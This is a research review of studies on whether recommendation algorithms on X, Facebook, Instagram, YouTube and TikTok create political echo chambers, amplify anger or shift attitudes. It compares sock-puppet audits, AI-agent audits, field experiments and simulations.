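The algorithm's small shift to the right brought the feeds of left-leaning accounts, whose chronological feeds were further left than the people they followed, closer to the average of those people. It moved the feeds of neutral and right-leaning accounts further from the political middle. The shift in left-leaning accounts' feeds may partly reflect fewer political tweets rather than more conservative authors. Election tweets fell from 30.5% to 24.9% of those feeds, and authors who avoid politics score close to zero.

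The algorithm also removed most links to other websites. The researchers found links in about 21% of tweets in the chronological feeds, compared with 4% in the algorithmic ones. In a 2023 field experiment on X, the algorithmic feed showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets and more from conservatives and activists, according to Nature Asia. However, Duskin and colleagues cite a study of real users by Wang and colleagues (2024), which found that Twitter's algorithmic feed showed less news but drew it from less extreme sources.

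The automated accounts never liked, posted or reposted anything. Duskin and colleagues made them passive partly to isolate the effect of the network, and they note that most Twitter users hardly ever post. But someone who never posts may still like tweets or linger over them, and critics of personalization think the algorithm narrows feeds by learning from this behaviour. The audit shows that the network matters much more than the algorithm at the outset, but not how much the algorithm narrows a feed once it has learned a user's habits.

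### More opponents, and more anger

Paired feeds from real users reflect those habits. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each feed of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The users then judged the politics and tone of each tweet, shown in random order. The percentages below come from an earlier version of the paper, except the moderate share, which is the remainder after subtracting the shares for the two political sides.

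| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Moderate | 41% | 34% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |

Milli and colleagues found no evidence of a filter bubble. The algorithm amplified tweets from the other political side more than tweets from the reader's own side, even though it had years of data on many users' behaviour to learn from.

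It is unclear whether the algorithmic feed showed readers a wider range of opinion than the chronological feed. Readers saw about 4.4 tweets from their own side for each tweet from the other side in the chronological feed, and about 3.1 in the algorithmic one. By that measure, the algorithm widened the range, but it also showed a larger share of tweets from both sides and a smaller share from moderates. Duskin and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier sock-puppet audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in which Twitter's algorithm showed more sources but favoured niche partisan accounts over bipartisan ones.

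Angry posts are also a poor sample of what opponents think. Suppose a progressive sees two conservative posts about immigration, one raising a concern about housing and one calling progressives traitors. If the algorithm replaces the housing post with another insult, she sees the same number of conservative posts but no longer sees the argument about housing. Keuchenius and colleagues' objection to echo chamber studies applies here too, since insults and conversations both add to a count of contacts between camps.

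An angry post can still alert readers to a grievance that nobody they follow has mentioned, and they would learn even less from a feed with almost no opponents. However, participants felt slightly worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's tweets than after reading the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues didn't measure how many arguments the tweets contained. The algorithm showed people more opponents, but it probably widened the range of arguments they saw by less than that increase suggests.

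Giving users the tweets they say they want wouldn't necessarily broaden the opinions they see. Participants said they wanted the political tweets in the algorithmic feed less than those in the chronological feed. Reranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by their stated preferences reduced hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

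### Why ranking can favour posts that readers dislike

In August 2026, news outlets reported that X promotes "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding (e.g. Bonk, *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, 2026; Gault, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study they covered, compares the values people hold with the values expressed in their feeds.

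In September and October 2024, 715 American X users ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, in a questionnaire and shared their recommendation and following feeds. A language model identified the values expressed in each post. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between how strongly each person held the values and how common those values were in their feeds. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and −1 would mean they were reversed.

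Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts by accounts they followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. But the correlation with the values that For You amplified was −0.15. Epstein and colleagues calculated amplification only among posts from followed accounts, so strangers' posts can't explain the result. The ranking itself favoured posts that clashed somewhat with the reader's values. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

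Replies may be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the match was much weaker for posts they replied to, and slightly negative for Democrats. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A post that makes people argue could therefore rank above one they quietly agree with. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't tested the explanation experimentally.

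These results contradict the idea that engagement ranking just shows users posts that match their values. They don't show that users saw more opposing opinions, because accounts with opposing politics can express the same values. For example, progressive and conservative accounts can both post about public safety or caring for neighbours. The researchers have built a browser extension that reranks feeds by the user's own values, but Epstein acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that it could produce feeds that mostly echo personal tastes.

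An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also looked only at followed accounts but found a result closer to a filter bubble. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter's ranking amplified the far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%, with a plausible range of 5% to 43%. The same participants saw fewer tweets from right-leaning accounts they followed, although that difference could be due to chance. The two studies may not conflict, because this one classified authors by their politics and the other classified posts by their values. A left-wing author's post angrily quoting a conservative could count as like-minded in this study and as a clash of values in the other.

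X may have changed since these studies, as the feeds they examined all date from 2024 or earlier. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a second-hand account of a claim by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, that the platform had cut recommendations of provocative posts by an order of magnitude.

### AI agents on X after the 2024 election

Passive sock puppets can't show how an algorithm responds to a user. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues gave 1,120 accounts to agents run by the language model GPT-4o. The agents had 14 personas, eight on the left and six on the right, based on census data and the Pew Research Center's political categories. Each persona had 80 accounts.

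Before the audit, the agents chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. From 5 to 28 November 2024, each account was scheduled to browse For You and Following four times a day each, for about ten minutes at a time. For every post, the agent decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The audit recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts. A language model classified the posts' politics, and separate software identified toxic language.

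The table shows how much more or less often each kind of post appeared in For You than in Following. A post counted as polarizing if it set social groups against each other in moral terms. A post could belong to several categories.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
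| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From high-reach authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, a difference of roughly one post in every 29.

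For You amplified right-leaning posts by about the same proportion for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which looks more like a general boost to such posts than personalization. It reduced left-leaning posts only for right-leaning accounts. This moved right-leaning accounts closer to an echo chamber, while left-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts and about as many left-leaning ones. Duskin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry two years earlier. In the 2024 audit by Ye and colleagues, accounts that followed nobody also saw more posts from the right than from the left.

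The 17% reduction is small in absolute terms. If every persona contributed equally, the percentages in the table imply that left-leaning posts fell from about 4.6% to 3.8% of what right-leaning accounts saw, a drop of less than one post in a hundred. Right-leaning posts rose from about 16% to 20%. These accounts already saw few left-leaning posts in their Following feeds, and the algorithm made that imbalance somewhat worse.

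The same calculation shows that left-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts (about 14%) than left-leaning ones (about 8%) even in their Following feeds. Milli and colleagues' human participants, most of whom were on the left, saw over four times as many political tweets from their own side as from the other. The agents' networks were therefore probably much less one-sided than real ones, perhaps because the agents had to choose from accounts that X suggested, which may have leaned right in November 2024. The audit's Following feeds are a poor model of feeds that people have built over years, and they can't show how much people narrow their own feeds.

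Morosini and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts saw 80.3% more toxic posts in For You, while right-leaning accounts saw no clear change. This adds to the evidence that For You shows people their opponents at their worst, though they didn't report which side wrote the toxic posts. Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that Democrats argue in the replies, which leads the algorithm to show them more provocative posts. This can't fully account for the increase, because Morosini and colleagues' agents could read replies but not write them. Other users' arguments may have made the posts more prominent for everyone, or the algorithm may have treated reading replies as a sign of interest.

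"High-reach" posts came from authors whose follower count was above the median in the sample. For You showed 3.4% more of them on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two camps' feeds changed in opposite directions. By the same rough calculation, high-reach posts fell from about 80% to 71% of what left-leaning accounts saw and rose from about 44% to 61% for right-leaning accounts. For You therefore made the two camps' feeds more alike in the size of the accounts they featured. The measure can't show whether attention became concentrated on a few very popular accounts, because an author just above the median counts the same as Elon Musk.

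Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer for some accounts, while keeping the agents' instructions the same. These changes had no consistent average effect, but the effects differed between personas by more than chance would explain.

Each account browsed both feeds, so the comparison between them is sound for these accounts. Whether it applies to people depends on how well GPT-4o imitates them, because its likes and follows influenced what the algorithm learned. The accounts were also new, and the audit covered three and a half weeks beginning on election day, when political posts were unusually prominent.

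### Why the audits and the simulation seem to disagree

Efstratiou and colleagues analysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected and found that people who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a party affiliation in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Pisani and colleagues' simulation of Italian Twitter, the Exposure–Engagement model, suggested instead that a chronological feed would make debate less segregated. Both results could be right, because they describe different behaviour, feeds and countries.

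The audit measured what people saw, while the simulation measured what they retweeted. Suppose Ana follows a left-wing politician, whose posts she often retweets, and a centrist newspaper, whose posts she retweets occasionally. Her two possible feeds contain 20 posts each:

| Source | Following feed | Recommendation feed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing politician | 10 | 14 |
| Centrist newspaper | 10 | 2 |
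| Right-wing strangers | 0 | 4 |

The recommendation feed shows Ana right-wing posts that she would otherwise miss, so an audit of exposure finds more mixing between left and right. But she doesn't retweet those posts, and she now has fewer chances to retweet the newspaper. If conservatives also retweet the newspaper, fewer retweets from Ana would weaken a link between the two camps, and a study of retweets would find more segregation. Milli and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since the algorithmic feed they studied had more tweets from opponents and fewer from moderates, although they didn't record retweets.

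The real chronological feeds also contained posts from everyone the participants followed, while the simulated one contained only posts from leaders whom the user had recently retweeted. Because the model's users could never retweet anyone new, the simulation could measure the loss of the centrist newspaper in the example, but not any gain from seeing strangers' posts.

Finally, the audit divided American users into left and right, while the simulation identified any groups of Italian leaders with separate audiences. If supporters of two left-wing Italian parties began to retweet each other's politicians, segregation would fall in the simulation, but a left–right measure would hardly change. The Italian data also ended in 2022, before the American feeds were collected and before Musk's changes to Twitter had taken effect.

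The audits are better evidence of the range of opinions people see, because the simulation had no record of what appeared on anyone's screen. The simulation is more informative about which opinions people pass on. A study that recorded what the same people see and retweet in each feed, in both Italy and the United States, would show whether a recommendation feed can increase contact between camps while weakening the accounts that connect them.

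## What experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube show

Before the 2020 American election, Meta let academics change the feeds of randomly chosen users who had consented. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

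The results are dated because Facebook's Feed has changed. In 2020, it drew mainly on friends, Pages and groups that users had chosen, whereas in mid-2026 recommended posts from unconnected sources made up more than a third of its views. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the effects of ranking posts from sources users chose, but weak evidence about feeds full of strangers' posts.

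### Three changes to Facebook's Feed

Three experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, ran for three months in late 2020. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one, and did the same for about 21,000 Instagram users. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) removed reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) moved posts from politically like-minded sources down the feed.

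Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and used the audience of each Page and group to estimate its politics. A source was "like-minded" if it leaned the same way as the user and "cross-cutting" if it leaned the other way. The classification covered all posts, political or not, so a conservative friend's holiday photo counted as like-minded content for a conservative.

| Share of what participants saw | Standard feed | Newest first | No reshares | Like-minded sources moved down |
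|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Everything else | 25.6% | 33.2% | 29.2% | 35.9% |
| Like-minded posts per cross-cutting post | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The last row, and "everything else" for two of the feeds, are calculated from the published shares.

The newest-first feed showed people less from both their own side and the other side, and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. The balance between the two sides did not change, probably because the ranked and newest-first feeds drew on the same friends, Pages and groups. These included far more like-minded sources than opposing ones.

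Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, shifted the mix of political tweets towards those from users' opponents in the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, but it could also add posts from accounts the user didn't follow. On both platforms, the ranked feed gave moderates a smaller share than the newest-first feed did.

Political posts made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, and switching to the newest-first feed increased that share by 15.2%. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from about 2.6% to 4.4%, while the share of uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% to 1.8%. On Instagram, political posts rose by 4.8% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 22.1%, but uncivil posts did not decrease. A newest-first feed can therefore be calmer but less reliable, because it neither promotes posts that provoke comments nor demotes low-quality news.

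Participants with the newest-first feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the standard feed. They spent 37% more time there than the average American monthly user, compared with 73% more for participants with the standard feed. According to Iyer, participants moved some of their time to other apps, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Someone who gets a following feed on one app may therefore end up watching more recommended videos on another.

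Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news afterwards. Guess told Princeton SPIA, in *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares hardly changed the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting posts in this experiment, although reposts helped create opposing camps in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues. The experiment left everyone's existing connections in place, so it did not test whether years of reshares had helped form them.

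Only the experiment that directly reduced posts from like-minded sources changed the balance of people's feeds much. On a typical day, 143 of the 267 posts an average participant saw in the standard feed came from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 in the altered feed. Nyhan and colleagues had chosen the strongest reduction that would not leave some feeds nearly empty. Participants still preferred their own side. They engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they saw, and a smaller share of the cross-cutting ones, than with the standard feed.

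### No measurable change in attitudes

None of the three changes had a measurable effect on affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues also found no effect on ideological extremity, views of the candidates or belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ. They tested 272 effects on subgroups, including people with especially one-sided feeds, and none was statistically significant.

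On Twitter, Milli and colleagues did find small effects on people's feelings about both sides, but they asked immediately after each tweet. Guess and colleagues surveyed people between two weeks and three months into their experiment. This may explain the different results, since a post can briefly irritate someone without changing what they think of the other party a month later.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), a commentary on the Meta studies, Solomon Messing, a political scientist who used to work at Facebook, cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham. The review argued that the experiments could not detect small effects that might compound. A three-month experiment may also come too late to undo the effects of years of use, and experiments on individuals leave everyone else's feed unchanged.

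### Available, seen and engaged with

Another Meta study measured segregation across the whole platform. In *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (2023), González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues analysed political news links and 208 million American users between September 2020 and February 2021. For each link, they compared three audiences:

- The *potential* audience could have seen the link, given their friends, Pages and groups.
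- The *exposed* audience saw it in their feeds.
- The *engaged* audience clicked, liked, commented on or reshared it.

The researchers measured segregation with an index that runs from 0, when conservatives and liberals see the same news, to 1, when they see no news in common. If the average conservative sees links whose audience is 75% conservative, and the average liberal sees links whose audience is 40% conservative, the index is the difference, 0.35. When the researchers grouped links by website, they found about this much segregation among the people who saw the links.

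González-Bailón and colleagues concluded that segregation is higher among people who see content than among those who could have seen it, and higher still among those who engage with it, so both Facebook's ranking and users' own choices add to segregation. Messing disputed the claim about ranking in a letter to *Science*, which published it with a reply from González-Bailón and Lazer as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing; González-Bailón and Lazer, 2023).

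The dispute is about whether to measure the audiences of whole websites or of individual pages. If a newspaper runs two articles, one read by 100 conservatives and the other by 100 liberals, the index is 0 when the newspaper is counted as one website, because its audience is evenly mixed, and 1 when the articles are counted separately, because no conservative and liberal read the same one. The choice is especially important for sites such as YouTube, which host material from every political camp.

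Segregation measured by website rose after Facebook ranked the posts. Overall segregation was already higher before ranking when measured by page, and ranking made no meaningful difference to that measure. Messing suggests that Facebook's ranking may have reduced the number of links shown to sites with mixed content, which would make the feed look more segregated by website even if the audiences of individual stories were no more divided.

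González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the page-level average hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for links posted by users and Pages but greatly reduced it for links posted in groups. They also pointed out that the block of uniformly conservative news was larger after ranking. Messing accepts that the increases exist but considers them small.

The page-level figures are the better measure of what people saw, and González-Bailón and colleagues warned that website-level figures understate segregation. The page-level figures suggest that ranking added little to the separation overall, although it probably added some for certain sources and users. Most of the separation was already present in the posts available to each user. Users' own choices may not account for all of it, because Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and groups had helped determine which posts were available.

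Links posted by Pages and in groups had more segregated audiences than links posted by friends. People's friends include relatives and colleagues with different politics, but people can choose Pages and groups purely by interest or politics. The range of opinion in a following feed therefore depends on the kinds of accounts in it. By Meta's count, groups and publicly followed accounts together now supply more of Facebook's Feed than friends do. This may make the posts from friends, groups and followed accounts, taken together, more one-sided than a feed of friends alone.

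### The emergency changes after the election

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard feed in these experiments was not Facebook's usual one. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

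Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to measure views of more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower. This period covers a little over half of the experiment, and Meta has not disclosed exactly when most of the changes took effect.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. If the emergency measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 22% lower than the newest-first feed's without them. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the measures could explain a large part of the difference, though not all of it.

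Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This addresses only part of the objection, because readers also needed to know that the ranking had changed during the experiment, especially to draw conclusions about Facebook in ordinary times.

The objection is much weaker for echo chambers. Nyhan and colleagues' control group used the standard feed over the same period, and the share of posts from like-minded sources stayed stable at 53.7%. If the emergency changes had made people's feeds much more or less one-sided, that share should have risen or fallen.

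A newer paper from the project also makes it less likely that the changes hid an effect on attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that reduced exposure to such sources by about 70% on both platforms and again found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its data are from the same election as the other papers' data.

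### Separating preference from recommendation on YouTube

YouTube relies more on recommendations than Facebook did in 2020, but a record of what people watch does not show how much of their viewing those recommendations caused. If a conservative watches ten conservative videos, YouTube may have suggested them, or the viewer may have looked for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two by using bots that imitated real users.

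The researchers took viewing histories from an American panel of desktop computer users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each of 125 selected histories, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would learn the same preferences for each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose sidebar videos at random, and the third chose homepage videos at random.

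The researchers then calculated:

Preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the videos chosen by a rule

If the videos a user watched next had an average score of 0.20 and the recommended ones averaged 0.08, the researchers would attribute the difference of 0.12 to the user's preference. A positive difference means that the videos the user watched were more partisan than the recommended ones.

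The paths hardly differed for users who watched mostly centrist news. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, all three rules led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices, and the gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right material. A further experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than sidebar recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Accounts with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a centrist user had watched. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those shown to a centrist. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts with a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. This is evidence against a loop that traps people after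 they change their habits, but the quick adjustment doesn't help people who never change them.

The "preference" in the formula partly reflects YouTube's influence, because real users had chosen from its recommendations too. An average score closer to zero doesn't necessarily mean more variety, since it could come from centrist videos alone or from a mixture of left and right. The study also compares recommendations with everything a person watched, rather than with a feed of channels they subscribe to. When the accounts copying the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' three most-watched channels, the results were very similar.

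The researchers also repeated the comparison using a popularity score based on views, likes and comments. They found no consistent effect of the recommender in either direction, so YouTube's recommendations didn't clearly lead viewers towards more popular videos than the ones they chose for themselves.

The results apply to desktop viewing in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to show less "borderline" content, so the results cannot show whether earlier versions led people to extremes. They also exclude phones, so they provide little evidence about short videos that play one after another.

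Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on opinions in the short term. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments could test whether one session starts to change someone's politics, but not whether hundreds of sessions do.

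### Political narrowing on TikTok

On TikTok, recommendations can follow a user's politics closely. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports a sock-puppet audit run in New York, Texas and Georgia from April to November 2024. In two groups, each account spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching its For You page. A third group had no political training. The researchers analysed 323 successful runs, in which the accounts watched about 394,000 videos.

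Accounts trained on either party's videos saw more content aligned with that party than untrained accounts did. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking a party, rather than supporting one, accounted for most of these differences. Likes, views and follower counts could not explain them.

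As on X, right-leaning accounts therefore came closer to an echo chamber than left-leaning ones did.

Ibrahim and colleagues also report that partisan accounts received more content from their own side "over time". Each account ran for only a week, so this trend compares new accounts at different stages of the campaign and does not show that individual feeds became steadily narrower. A growing supply of partisan videos could have produced the trend. During each account's week, political recommendations jumped after the training and then declined, but stayed far above the level for untrained accounts.

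The audit could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up about a quarter of those recommended, but a check of a sample of the rest found a similar partisan mix. Its accounts also watched 400 videos favoring one party in a day, which few people do.

Watching partisan videos may not be enough to personalize TikTok politically. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts and found that passive watching did not meaningfully personalize their recommendations, so they also had the accounts search actively. This conflicts with the 2024 audit, which might be because the accounts watched different amounts or because TikTok changed. The 2026 audit also cites earlier research suggesting that TikTok devotes 30–50% of the For You feed to a user's known interests and the rest to new material. That would limit how narrow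 the feed can get, but the new material may not include opposing political views.

Neither audit compared For You with TikTok's Following page. The audits show that recommendations can become politically one-sided, but not that recommendations are more one-sided than the accounts a real user follows.

### How rare are echo chambers?

Sceptics argue that complete echo chambers are rare under any kind of feed, and that the online world mostly reproduces existing divisions. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* that evidence gathered since Pariser's book challenges the assumption that recommendation algorithms mainly create uniform environments. Messing adds that affective polarization has fallen in Britain, Japan and Germany, although people there use social media too. That is a good argument that social media alone is not enough to cause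 polarization, but it doesn't show how mixed people's feeds are.

The best figures on that come from Nyhan and colleagues' data on all adult Facebook users in the United States in mid-2020:

| Share of feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Up to 25% | 23.1% |

Whether these figures support the sceptics depends on how an echo chamber is defined. About one user in five was in one if the threshold is more than three-quarters of posts coming from like-minded sources, and about half were if it is a simple majority. Users with mixed feeds did not necessarily see much from their opponents, since only 32.2% of users got a quarter or more of their feed from cross-cutting sources. Much of the rest came from sources in the political middle.

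Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so people whose friends mostly share their politics may still mostly see nonpolitical posts from them, such as baby photos. But political posts alone were somewhat more segregated, with 29% of users getting more than three-quarters of them from like-minded sources.

The claim that people are no more segregated online than offline has less direct support. Nyhan and colleagues observe that the dominance of like-minded sources on Facebook mirrors people's tendency to associate with others like themselves in real life. But they did not compare participants' feeds with their conversations at home or at work, so the study cannot show which was more one-sided. Pages and groups are linked to segregation on Facebook, and people choose them more freely than they choose relatives or colleagues, which gives some reason to expect more segregation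 online.

The averages also don't show how many people had such one-sided feeds. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so the 20.6% with these feeds is roughly 48 million people. Frequent use doesn't explain this, because the proportion was almost the same, at 21.1%, among people who used Facebook every day.

The most isolated news audiences were on the right. The Center for Social Media and Politics reports that far more political news links reached almost only conservatives than reached almost only liberals. Of the widely posted political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though such links were a very small share of the total. On YouTube, histories dominated by far-right videos made up 1.12% of Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample. Average results could hide a recommender's failures for such a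 small group, so the researchers deliberately included more of these viewers.

Experiments have not shown that changing this minority's feeds changes their minds. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effects among people who had started with the most like-minded content, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found none among those who had seen the most from untrustworthy sources. Both experiments reduced people's exposure to such content. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues did not test increasing like-minded content, though making a mixed feed one-sided could have a larger effect than the change they tested.

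## How recommendations change whom people follow

Most of the comparisons so far treat a user's Following feed as the feed they would have without an algorithm. That is correct only if recommendations don't influence whom people follow.

Suppose 10% of the political posts from the accounts Ana first followed on X are conservative. During a year of using For You, she follows several conservatives whose posts it recommends. Conservative posts now make up 15% of the political posts in her Following feed and 18% in For You. An audit comparing the two feeds would find an amplification ratio of 1.2 (18 divided by 15), but the share in For You is 1.8 times the share from her original follows. If she switches to the Following feed, the share falls only to 15%, because she still follows the accounts she found through For You.

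If Ana is progressive, the new follows give her feed more variety than she would have found by herself, but they may give it less if she is conservative.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on this question, a field experiment that the researchers ran in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the default For You feed and 24% used the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

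This amounts to two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off for people who had used For You.

| Answer in the second survey | Stayed on Following | Switched to For You | Stayed on For You | Switched to Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
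| Consider investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Turning on the algorithm made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. This is a small shift, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th.

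Switching the For You feed off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and could easily be due to chance. Three times as many people had started on For You as on the chronological feed, so a shortage of participants can't explain this result. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the experiment could rule out a shift back of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that this difference between switching on and switching off was their most striking finding and they had not expected it to be so clear.

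Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification. The shift in views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### What For You added and removed

At the start of the experiment, 784 participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, and 599 did so at the end. A language model then classified the posts and the accounts that posted them.

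| Content | Following feed | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per post, average | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Likes per post, median | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

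A few very popular posts raise both averages, so the medians describe a typical post better. The median post in For You had about 23 times as many likes as the median post in the newest-first feed. This is consistent with the criticism that recommendation concentrates attention on a few posts, but the ratio overstates the effect. Posts in a newest-first feed have had less time to collect likes, and For You itself helps produce the likes on the posts it promotes. The figures also don't show that the algorithm favoured authors with many followers.

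News outlets' share of the feed fell by more than half, or 15.5 percentage points by the researchers' adjusted estimate. Activists and entertainers took their place.

The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups of users, which looks more like a general shift to the right than a filter bubble on each side. For Democrats, the share rose from about one post in 19 to one in 11, so they saw a somewhat wider range of opinion, although nine in ten of their political posts still came from the left. Republicans and independents already saw slightly more conservative posts than liberal ones, and the algorithm widened that gap a little. But in both groups, the algorithm promoted activists' posts more strongly when they matched the reader's own politics.

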